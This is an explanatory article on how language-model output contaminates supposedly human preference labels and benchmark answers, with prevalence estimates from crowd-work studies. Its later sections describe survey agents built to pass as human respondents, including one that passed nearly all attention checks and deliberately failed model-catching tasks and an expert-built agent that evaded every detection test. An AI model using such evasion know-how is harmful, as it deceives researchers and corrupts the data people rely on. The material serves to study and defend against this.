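# Model-contaminated human data in feedback training and evaluation

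## How human judgments enter the training and testing of language models

Model-contaminated human data is data that its collector records as a person's own judgment or writing although a language model produced or shaped it. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The companies and research groups that build these models rely on people for both training and testing. In training, people provide examples of good answers and judge which of two answers is better. In testing, people supply the correct answers, or a typical human score, for developers to compare with the model's results. Many of these people are paid to work online, where the data collector can't see them, and they have had access to capable language models since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

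### Who does the work

Crowd workers supplied much of the early labour. A business splits a large job into small tasks, posts them on a website and pays a fee for each one completed. Amazon opened the best-known marketplace of this kind, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. Businesses and researchers, whom the site called requesters, used it for many purposes, including surveys, content moderation and AI training. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the site, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people signed up and that the work was typically underpaid. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026.

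The datasets behind the most popular language models now come from professional workforces. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to September 2026, describes this trade from the buyer's side. An AI lab signs a contract with a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters. A rater, or annotator, is anyone paid to label, compare or write text for AI training or testing. The lab and vendor agree on a long instruction document that covers priorities and corner cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract of about $500,000, and the lab expects to discard a good part of the early batches. Raters for mathematics and programming are in high demand, so the lab has to book them weeks ahead. One comparison between two answers costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Because the lab works through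 the vendor, it receives only the finished labels.

Raters do several different jobs. Some write example answers, from which a model learns to answer questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe much later work copied, used on the order of 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people. Other raters read a prompt and two replies, then mark on a scale which reply is better. The scale may have five points with a tie in the middle or, as in Anthropic's early work, eight points and no option for a tie. Anthropic kept only which side of the scale the rater marked, and this choice of A or B is called a preference label. Comparison suits raters because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Users also supply comparisons when a chat application shows them two replies and asks which they prefer.

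Raters also write adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw harmful or mistaken answers out of a model so that developers can find its weaknesses before the public does. This practice is called red teaming. People also take the same tests as the models to provide a human baseline. Every claim that a model performs "above human level" on some task depends on that baseline.

### From preference labels to a trained model

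A model trained only on web text continues the text it is given instead of answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B before fine-tuning. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies the name and then continues with senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. Fine-tuning on example answers fixes most of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps, is then used to improve qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness.

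The developer first has the model produce two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater says which is better. The preferred answer may still be wrong, only less so than the alternatives. If several raters compare the same answers, the developer has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The answers should come from the current model or a closely related one, because models write differently and a reward model is most useful when trained on the kind of text it will later score. Developers therefore collect new ratings as the model changes. Meta, for example, collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

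In the second step the developer fits a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for any answer. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that a rater picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths together. If one writes each strength as exp(r), this becomes

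P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference counts.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. Each label changes the scores in proportion to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so here a label that contradicts the current scores moves them almost three times as much as one that confirms them. The calculation does not depend on how the rater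 arrived at the choice, so a label copied from a chatbot has the same weight as one that took ten minutes of careful reading.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000), the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Left to itself the procedure would wander into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

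average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty limits the trouble without removing it. If optimisation goes on too long, the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include answers that grow long and confident without becoming more useful. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a quirk in the labels can become something that the language model pursues.

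Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model by gradient descent on the preference pairs themselves. It still learns from the same labels, so any flaws in them affect the language model without first passing through a reward model.

### Human data as the yardstick

Testing needs people because many questions have no answer that a program can look up, such as whether a summary is faithful, whether a comment is offensive, or which of two essays argues better. Developers ask people, treat their verdicts as correct, and score models by how often the models' answers match. These verdicts are called gold labels. Because human verdicts are slow and expensive, developers increasingly give the grading to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Someone still has to test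 the judge, usually by checking its choices against gold labels. Lambert notes research in which such judges contradict themselves and favour their own writing, which is a reason to keep checking them.

Developers also use gold labels to check raters' work. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes two common checks: comparing raters' labels with labels made by the system's designers, and measuring how often raters agree with one another. Agreement is reassuring if the question has a right answer. If the aim is to record what a population thinks, it's much less clear that raters should agree, and high agreement may only mean that the labels miss the range of opinion.

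### What both uses assume

Training on human data and testing against it both assume that the data contains information from a person that the model did not supply. Without that information, preference labels train a model on its own preferences as if they were a person's. Gold labels from the model under test are worse, because the developer then measures how well the model agrees with itself and reports the result as accuracy. Labels from a stronger model can teach a weaker one a good deal, and labs acquire such labels openly, knowing that a model produced them.

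How much turns on the person depends on why anyone asked a person in the first place, and here Coyne's paper is useful. It distinguishes three roles that raters may play:

- *Extension*: the rater applies the designers' own wishes to cases that the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike.
- *Evidence*: the rater gives independent grounds for believing something, either about the facts or about what a community thinks.
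- *Authority*: a representative group of raters has some standing to settle how the system should behave, whether or not there is a correct answer to find.

An extension label might still be useful if a model helped produce it, provided that the model reproduces the designers' wishes faithfully. Labels used as evidence are more vulnerable, because a judgment copied from another adds no new evidence. Labels used as authority seem the most vulnerable. On Coyne's account, their authority comes from the raters being a random or representative part of the public, and a language model is not a member of the public, however sensible its answers. Coyne also thinks that designers seldom make clear which role they want labels to play, so a lab that discovers model-written labels in its data may not know how much it has lost.

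Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace took its name from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine, built by Wolfgang von Kempelen, that had a human player concealed inside. The marketplace let a computer program send a task to a person and get back the result as if another program had done it. *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), the launch notice from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, described this as "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006) reports that an Amazon vice-president was fond of using the phrase for the platform, while IEEE Spectrum reports that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, applied it to the workers, who appeared on the site as numbers without names.

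In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, studied Mechanical Turk workers who were supposed to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that a third or more of the workers had used a language model. They also noted that a requester could prompt the model directly and probably pay less. At Lambert's prices, a human label costs a dollar or more, at least a hundred times as much as a model's label, which costs under a cent.

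### What people still supply in 2026

Because human labels cost much more than AI labels, few developers rely on human labels alone. The nearest substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model openly takes the rater's place. Anthropic documented the first large-scale use in 2022 and called the method Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model then reads a prompt, two answers and one or more of the principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. RLHF then proceeds as usual. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but have biases that run through the whole dataset.

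Other parts of training need no human opinion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the result determines the reward. The Allen Institute for AI named the method in 2024 with Tülu 3, an openly documented model that used it in a short final stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek made it the main part of R1's training, running it at large scale until performance levelled off and adding preference-based reward models only in the last stage. By 2026 several developers, including Nvidia and DeepSeek, were training ten or more specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then teaching a single model to imitate them all.

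Some work, such as a research report, is not purely a matter of taste, but no program can mark it right or wrong as it could an arithmetic answer. Developers often use rubrics for this kind of work. A language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a model grades the answers against the list. For example, one criterion might be that the reply must name exactly five artefacts from five different cultures.

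The work left to people varies by stage. They write far fewer example answers than they used to. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly from other models, and Lambert judges that strong models now write better examples than most people a lab could hire in large numbers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still write prompts, which determine the subjects the training covers, and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

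The need for human preference labels is disputed. Academic experiments find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, especially on chat, yet by Lambert's account the leading labs still pay for human preferences and regard them as a competitive advantage. Nvidia has been unusually open about combining human labels, from the vendor Scale AI, with model feedback for its Nemotron models. Some studies favour giving the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. The proportions of human and AI labels used for the newest models are not public, so outsiders can't say how much human labels still shape a given model's behaviour.

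In testing, LLM judges now do much of the grading, but people still make the benchmarks and their correct answers. If labs send people the comparisons that are hardest for models, the remaining human work will tend to be slow and difficult, and raters paid by the item will have even more reason to ask a model for help.

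## What makes human data contaminated

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father died last week and that he can't face clearing out the flat. The chatbot replies with one sentence of sympathy and a list of six things to do. A rater reads the exchange, marks whether the reply is kind, and types a sentence explaining why. The developer now has the rater's verdict and written reason as data.

Human data is contaminated if a language model produced or shaped its content and the developer recorded it as the rater's own. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule. If the form has no box for reporting AI use, every answer is recorded under the rater's name, and a developer may allow chatbots but not know which answers came from them. Contamination usually comes from covert use, in which a rater uses a model that the data collector has not allowed or does not know about. Sanctioned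 assistance, which the collector provides, designs and records, does not contaminate the data, although it can still change what raters decide.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about this problem. Nine reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions did not forbid. Their disclosure let the team exclude them when it analysed opinions about the effects of AI use. Without it, their AI-written answers would have been contaminated data.

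The contamination share, c, is the fraction of items in a human dataset that a model produced or decided. It excludes items in which a model changed only the wording, so a dataset may contain some contaminated sentences even when c is zero.

### Similar problems with other causes

Declared synthetic data, such as AI feedback, is not contaminated, because its users know where it came from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must publish a summary of their training content that lists synthetic data separately from private datasets, scraped data and user data. A lab that unknowingly bought model-written labels from a vendor would list them in the wrong category.

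Label noise can occur without any model involvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the term for raters' mistakes and disagreements, and treats separately the questions on which no single preference is correct. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button adds noise, and a rater who has no real opinion may add it too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had just given, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Labels from humans therefore don't always reflect settled preferences, and the usual accuracy test might not expose the bad ones. In Wu's experiments, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved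 the reward signal but barely changed standard accuracy.

Poisoning means deliberately submitting false data to change the resulting model or published result. Most contamination has no such aim. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants often only want to write more fluently, save effort or get through complicated instructions. The two can overlap, for instance if someone floods a survey with artificial respondents to shift its outcome.

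Human data is contaminated when a model's output gets into the human answers. In AI testing, "contamination" usually means the reverse, that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies the ways test material reaches a model, from direct exposure in training to a model obtaining the answers during the test. Keeping the test private blocks only direct exposure. It doesn't keep model output out of the answer key if the person who wrote the key used a chatbot.

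### Partial mediation, full delegation and spillover

Rilla and colleagues use the term LLM Pollution for the involvement of language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. Two of their three variants are *partial mediation* and *full delegation*. In partial mediation, participants use a model for part of the work, such as translating the instructions, finding ideas or improving an answer. In full delegation, a model-based agent reads the study, clicks through the consent form and completes the questionnaire, returning control to the person if it meets a test for bots. There is no clear cut-off between the two. Answers in the team's pilot study included phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", which could have come from either.

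*Spillover* covers changes in people's behaviour that come from their expectations or past experience of language models, whether or not a model is present. It takes at least three forms:

- *Anticipatory*: the rater suspects that a model invented the grieving man, and judges the reply less carefully.
- *Residual*: earlier chatbot use has changed the rater's wording or habits of thought.
- *Normative*: AI use has become so ordinary that the rater thinks it acceptable to ask a chatbot, even where the instructions discourage it.

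Spillover fits poorly under a definition that requires a model to be involved. The preprint *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) already had this tension, as it describes people changing their behaviour "even when none are involved". The effect seems real. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, ran two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI altered how people dealt with one another, including their shared language and what they paid attention to. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, also counts spillover as a form of contamination.

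There are still good reasons to leave it out. The anticipating rater still makes the judgment, so a record that attributes it to the rater is accurate. Residual influence has no boundary. If it counted, c would approach 1 in almost any dataset collected since chatbots became common, and would no longer distinguish one dataset from another. The remedies also differ, because blocking chatbots during a task does nothing about past exposure, and Rilla and colleagues warn that tighter controls against delegation may make anticipatory spillover worse. Normative spillover is better understood as a cause of contamination, because it leads people to consult a model on the task itself.

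The definition should therefore count data as contaminated only if a model's output on the task itself enters the answer. The drawback is that a researcher who wants to study people whose thinking AI has not influenced may find uncontaminated data just as unsuitable.

### Hard cases

Contamination is hard to define largely because it depends on which part of an answer the collector wanted from the person. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, classified how people used ChatGPT during paid studies on Prolific, a recruitment site. Their codebook counts a response as assisted if the model supplied or materially added content that the study sought from the participant, whether or not the study allowed ChatGPT. Editing or translating an answer whose substance came from the participant is classed separately, as is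 help with the instructions. A language model applied the codebook, and the lead author checked 100 submissions by hand. The two agreed on whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response in 88% of submissions, but on whether it had given any usable help in only 82%, so help in general seems harder to identify than added content.

A spell-checker that corrects the rater's typing doesn't change the verdict, and a simple one isn't a language model. Asking a chatbot to correct the written reason is riskier. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, to edit, along with an expert's comments. Even when asked only to fix grammar, the models often changed the meaning. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. In the edited version, America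 is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which removes the doubt and adds a condition. Similarly, a rater might write that a reply is kind, "I suppose", but made them feel hurried, and get back a sentence that calls it kind and practical. The verdict would still be the rater's, but the reason would be contaminated for anyone studying how raters explain themselves.

Researchers differ on how much AI use to accept. Velutharambath and colleagues asked when it is acceptable, and of the 120 who answered, 18% mentioned editing or grammar, 8% factual tasks and 5% help for non-native speakers, while 12% ruled out any use. The answers were free text, so the percentages count only people who raised each point, and more might have agreed if asked directly.

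**Translation by a non-native speaker.** If the rater writes the reason in Portuguese and a model translates it into English, the substance is still the rater's, but there is the same risk to the wording. The problem is more serious if the rater has a model translate the chatbot's reply before judging it, because kindness depends on tone and the translation may be warmer or colder than the original. The developer would then receive a sincere human judgment of a text the grieving man never saw.

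**A search that returns an AI summary.** A rater who looks up what to say to the bereaved may get an AI-written summary without asking for one. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the content the summary supplied, not on the rater's intent. General advice about condolences is background, as it would be if it came from a leaflet. A study by Abdulhai and colleagues offers some support for this view. They let 55 people use a chatbot while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 28 had it generate little text and used it mostly for information or advice, if at all. Their essays resembled those of 45 people who had no chatbot, whereas the heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the light users may have had more of their own to say.

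**A rater can get facts from a chatbot and still decide independently.** Suppose the reply includes the words "may his memory be a blessing", and the rater asks a chatbot where they come from. The rater learns that this is a customary Jewish condolence and decides that the reply is kind. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* explains that they contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a tool such as a calculator assists a person's own reasoning. Asking about the phrase is offloading, and the verdict is uncontaminated. If the task had been to identify the phrase, asking the chatbot would have contaminated the answer.

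If a rater pastes an exchange into a chatbot, asks whether the reply is kind and ticks the chatbot's answer, the verdict is contaminated because the chatbot made the judgment. This is true even if the verdict is correct, and even if the rater would have reached it unaided. Nobody reading the data later could recognise the verdict as a model's, because a tick has no writing style.

**A taste formed by chatbots.** Another rater has talked to chatbots every day for years and has come to find lists of tips comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues regard a preference as more likely to be genuine if it stays stable over time, survives rewording of the question, predicts behaviour and fits with related attitudes. This rater's taste could meet all four criteria. It is a case of residual spillover, and the rater's verdict is uncontaminated, because people have always picked up their ideas of kindness from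 somewhere. Whether the verdict is useful depends on the study, and Lin argues that each study must specify the "target cognitive system" it is about. A study of how people judge kindness today should include this rater, but a study of how people judge without AI influence probably should not.

### When model help spoils the data

Contaminated data can still be good enough for its purpose. Coyne's three roles for raters (extension, evidence and authority) help to show when, because raters answer a different question in each role.

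Under **extension**, where raters stand in for the system's designers, raters are in effect asked, "Would our guidelines count this reply as kind?" InstructGPT's designers, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, generally screened out prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A chatbot that has the guidelines might well agree with the designers more often than a tired rater does, and a verdict copied from it would then still reflect their judgment. The copied verdict is wrong where the model reads the guidelines differently, for instance if the designers dislike lists in replies to the bereaved and the model does not. The designers can check for such differences by labelling a sample themselves. Coyne adds that the designers may themselves want to follow the community's view or some objective standard, in which case a verdict has to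 meet the demands of evidence as well.

A rating can be **evidence** about a fact, such as whether replies like this one comfort bereaved people. Coyne would choose raters who know about the subject, and someone recently bereaved may notice something hurtful that others miss. If a model tells a rater about a relevant research finding, the rater's verdict can become better evidence. But if five raters copy their verdict from the same chatbot, the developer has one judgment entered five times, and the raters' agreement adds very little evidence.

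Evidence may instead concern what a community thinks, and the rater can provide it in two ways. One is to estimate other people's views, by answering "Would most people find this reply kind?" A model might help with this, since it has learned from a vast amount of text how people use the word "kind", and its help spoils the answer only if it predicts opinion badly. The other is to report a personal reaction as one member of a representative sample. Every copied verdict then removes a person from the sample. Suppose 70% of people would find the reply kind, the chatbot's answer is always "kind", and the raters who copy it hold the same range of views as the rest. The recorded share is then

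(1 − c) × 0.70 + c × 1

With c at 0.2, this comes to 76%. The chatbot agrees with the majority and still distorts the result.

Under **authority**, the question is "Should the system answer grieving people like this?" Coyne does not think a lone rater has the standing to settle this. The representative group is a sort of "mini-legislature", and its authority probably also requires the designers' consent. A member of such a group can read a chatbot's summary of research on grief and still vote independently, much as a legislator can after consulting advisers. Translation may even strengthen the group's authority by including people who could not otherwise take part.

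A panel member who copies a chatbot's verdict undermines that authority. The member's authority comes from being selected, and it does not pass to the chatbot along with the decision, even though people with authority often delegate it and Coyne allows designers to do so. The problem is worse if the chatbot is the designers' own product, because their preferences may then influence the verdict through it. Coyne considers a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", since the group's authority depends on its independence from the designers.

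Coyne assigns most questions of style to extension, offensiveness to evidence about the community, and political controversy to authority. Kindness to a grieving user could plausibly fall under extension or evidence, and a rating alone does not show which the rater had in mind. A lab might collect kindness ratings to enforce its style guide and later use them to report what share of people found its replies kind. A rating copied from a chatbot could be adequate for the style guide but worthless for the report. Whether a rating is contaminated therefore depends on the claim someone uses it to support, and can change each time someone reuses the dataset.

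## How much supposedly human data is written by models

Nearly all published estimates come from writing tasks, because writing leaves traces that researchers can examine. The estimates range from under 10% to almost 50%. They can't be combined into a single rate because they differ in task, year, recruitment site and method, and some measure the share of people who used a model while others measure the share of answers written with one.

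### Estimates from written tasks

The best-known early figures date from June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Veselovsky and colleagues reran an old Mechanical Turk task in which workers summarised medical journal abstracts in about 100 words, for a dollar each. They chose it partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The task also depended on people writing the summaries, since the original study had asked how information gets lost when humans summarise it. They obtained 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

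An off-the-shelf detector recognised only six of ten summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 new ones that ChatGPT wrote from the task's instructions. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly. The classifier gives each text a probability of being synthetic, so the estimate depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 50% gives 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%). A cutoff of 98% gives 15, or 33% (20% to 45%).

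Keystroke logs, which the classifier never used, gave its labels some support. Five workers typed their whole summary into the box, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human. Pasting was little evidence of model use, because 41 of the 46 summaries involved it and many workers had pasted chunks of the abstract. The intervals allow for the small number of summaries but not for mistakes by the classifier. The task was also chosen because chatbots do it easily, so the results are a poor guide to other work.

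Four to six weeks later, the same three researchers and new co-authors repeated the exercise with 161 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) estimates language model use at between 33% and 35%, depending on which of three methods is used to count it. The researchers then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine combinations of requests and obstacles meant to reduce use. Use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when they told workers directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image so that its text couldn't be copied. Asking workers to summarise "in your own words" made no detectable difference.

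The second experiment also showed that workers underreport their use of models. Strict behavioural signs identified 31 workers who had used one, and only 11 of them admitted it. The often-repeated figure of one third comes from a survey that also relied on people's own reports. Zulkey (2024) reports for Stanford's business school that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. Some users probably didn't admit it. But the figure counts a person who has done this once the same as one who does it every day, so the share of answers that came from a model could be much lower.

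A more recent paper, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, logged the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% had submitted answers that they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter this. That figure could overestimate AI use, because some participants may have got their text from another person or a website. It could also be an underestimate, because the check misses anyone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out.

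By contrast, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste. Because many of the Mechanical Turk workers pasted from the source text, this figure is better read as the share of participants worth checking. Sehgal and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT use during paid Prolific studies, concluded that assisted submissions were rare and concentrated. The difference between 33% in 2023 and 9% in 2025 is not evidence that AI use has fallen, because the later studies used different tasks and included measures to prevent it.

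### Reports from researchers and contractors

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had run crowdsourcing studies with free-text answers, and 44 of those 100 had seen model-written responses in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, who could answer yes after seeing one such response in a thousand, so it doesn't give a value for c, the contamination share.

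People who worry about AI use were more likely to take the survey, which pushes its figure up. But many researchers may not have looked for model-written answers, which would push it down; among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. The usual clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers who spotted model-written answers. Only five had used automated detectors. Much of this data was meant for AI development. Of the 100 experienced researchers, 58 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train machine-learning models. Six of the 44 had left some model-written answers in the dataset without any special treatment.

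The evidence on the commercial workforce that trains the leading chatbots comes from journalism. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report of 22 September, describes contractors who lost their work on OpenAI projects for using AI. Such contractors rate ChatGPT's replies and criticise faults such as flattering the user. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained.

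Another of the documents sets rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. They may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very quick work, but are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a suspected contractor what raised the suspicion.

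Mercor, a company that hires some of these contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for it. One source said they saw AI use "all the time", with "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

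Anonymous testimony can't establish how often contractors covertly use models. Cox spoke to three contractors from OpenAI projects, and "tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%. People who have just been dismissed, or who dislike the work, may also be more willing to talk. But the written rules and Mercor's statement don't depend on the sources' honesty, and together they make it very likely that covert use occurs in paid feedback work for a leading lab. Dismissals include only the people who were caught, and the signs of model use listed in the rules mostly concern prose.

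### What survey agents can do and how often people use them

In the cases described so far, people opened the task themselves. Delegating the whole task requires a survey agent, which is a language model connected to software that passes it the page and carries out the model's clicks and typing. Much of the debate about how worried to be concerns these agents, and it has often confused whether an agent can pass as a person with how many agents are in use.

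For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built an agent that answered surveys as an invented person with a given age, income, education and politics, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also declined nearly all the tasks that researchers set to catch models, such as reciting the US Constitution, which are easy for a model but too hard for most people. Westwood estimated that the agent cost about $0.05 to complete a survey that pays $1.50. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each on average, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate led.

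To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the slower part of the system, which imitates a person's mouse and keyboard use. The 99.8% therefore shows that the answers were good enough, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would go unnoticed on a live site. Westwood did not claim that agents dominate survey panels, and thought their number might be impossible to measure exactly.

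Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing a survey is much easier than staying on a panel undetected. To earn money, an agent has to get an account, build a believable history and get past checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys. They also objected that critics lump agents together with people who get a chatbot's help on a few answers. These points seem right. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is less fair, since Westwood's manuscript offers the code that generated the responses and withholds only the scripts that enter them into a survey. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company.

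Claims to have found agents in real data have had a mixed record. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because of patterns in the response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they agreed with a critic who had shown that those patterns were not enough to establish that bots were present.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less everywhere else. The detected cases gave poor and inconsistent answers, so they looked more like scripted bots than language models.

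Prolific paid for this study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate, objected that outsiders can't check this because Prolific has not released the detector to them. An outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the work "rigorous". Nobody knows how many AI agents unlike the five tested the detector would miss.

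*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at five universities, provides a check on the result. The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary commercial agents often failed. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each, and counted the respondents who failed at least one of the five tests.

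| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These rates are higher than Gordon's, probably because the tests also catch people who paste or look things up, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst in both studies. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person, so the evidence in its favor doesn't come only from research that it funded. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its rate is a poor guide to the sites that new studies use.

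The flagged responses also changed a result. When asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among in-person respondents. Excluding the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

Cost was the usual explanation for why such capable agents are rare, but that explanation is getting weaker. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent configurations 40 times each on a survey for which people had been paid £0.75. Three configurations used free models on the team's own computer and cost only electricity, not counting the computer and setup time. The other six cost $0.04 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), just under $0.05 (Browser Use), $0.50 (Perplexity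 Comet and OpenAI's GPT Agent, each), $0.60 (GPT-4o with free browser software) and $1.81 (the commercial agent Manus).

Every configuration failed at least one check, though, and no single check reliably caught them all. Avoiding detection completely can be far more expensive. In Zhang's study, an expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that passed every one it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

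An agent that costs four cents a run and earns a dollar per accepted survey breaks even if one survey in 25 is accepted. The main obstacle is that platforms can ban accounts and make new ones hard to get. The low counts on well-run platforms are therefore probably due more to identity checks than to the price of a model, and they could rise quickly if those checks fail. Rilla and colleagues, who tested a single survey in January and February 2026, warn that current prevalence is a poor guide to future risk.

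### What the figures mean for preference labels

No direct estimate of c for preference labels appears to have been published. The figures above come from summaries, survey answers and the recollections of people who collect or produce data. None of the studies measured how many of a set of A-or-B choices a model had made.

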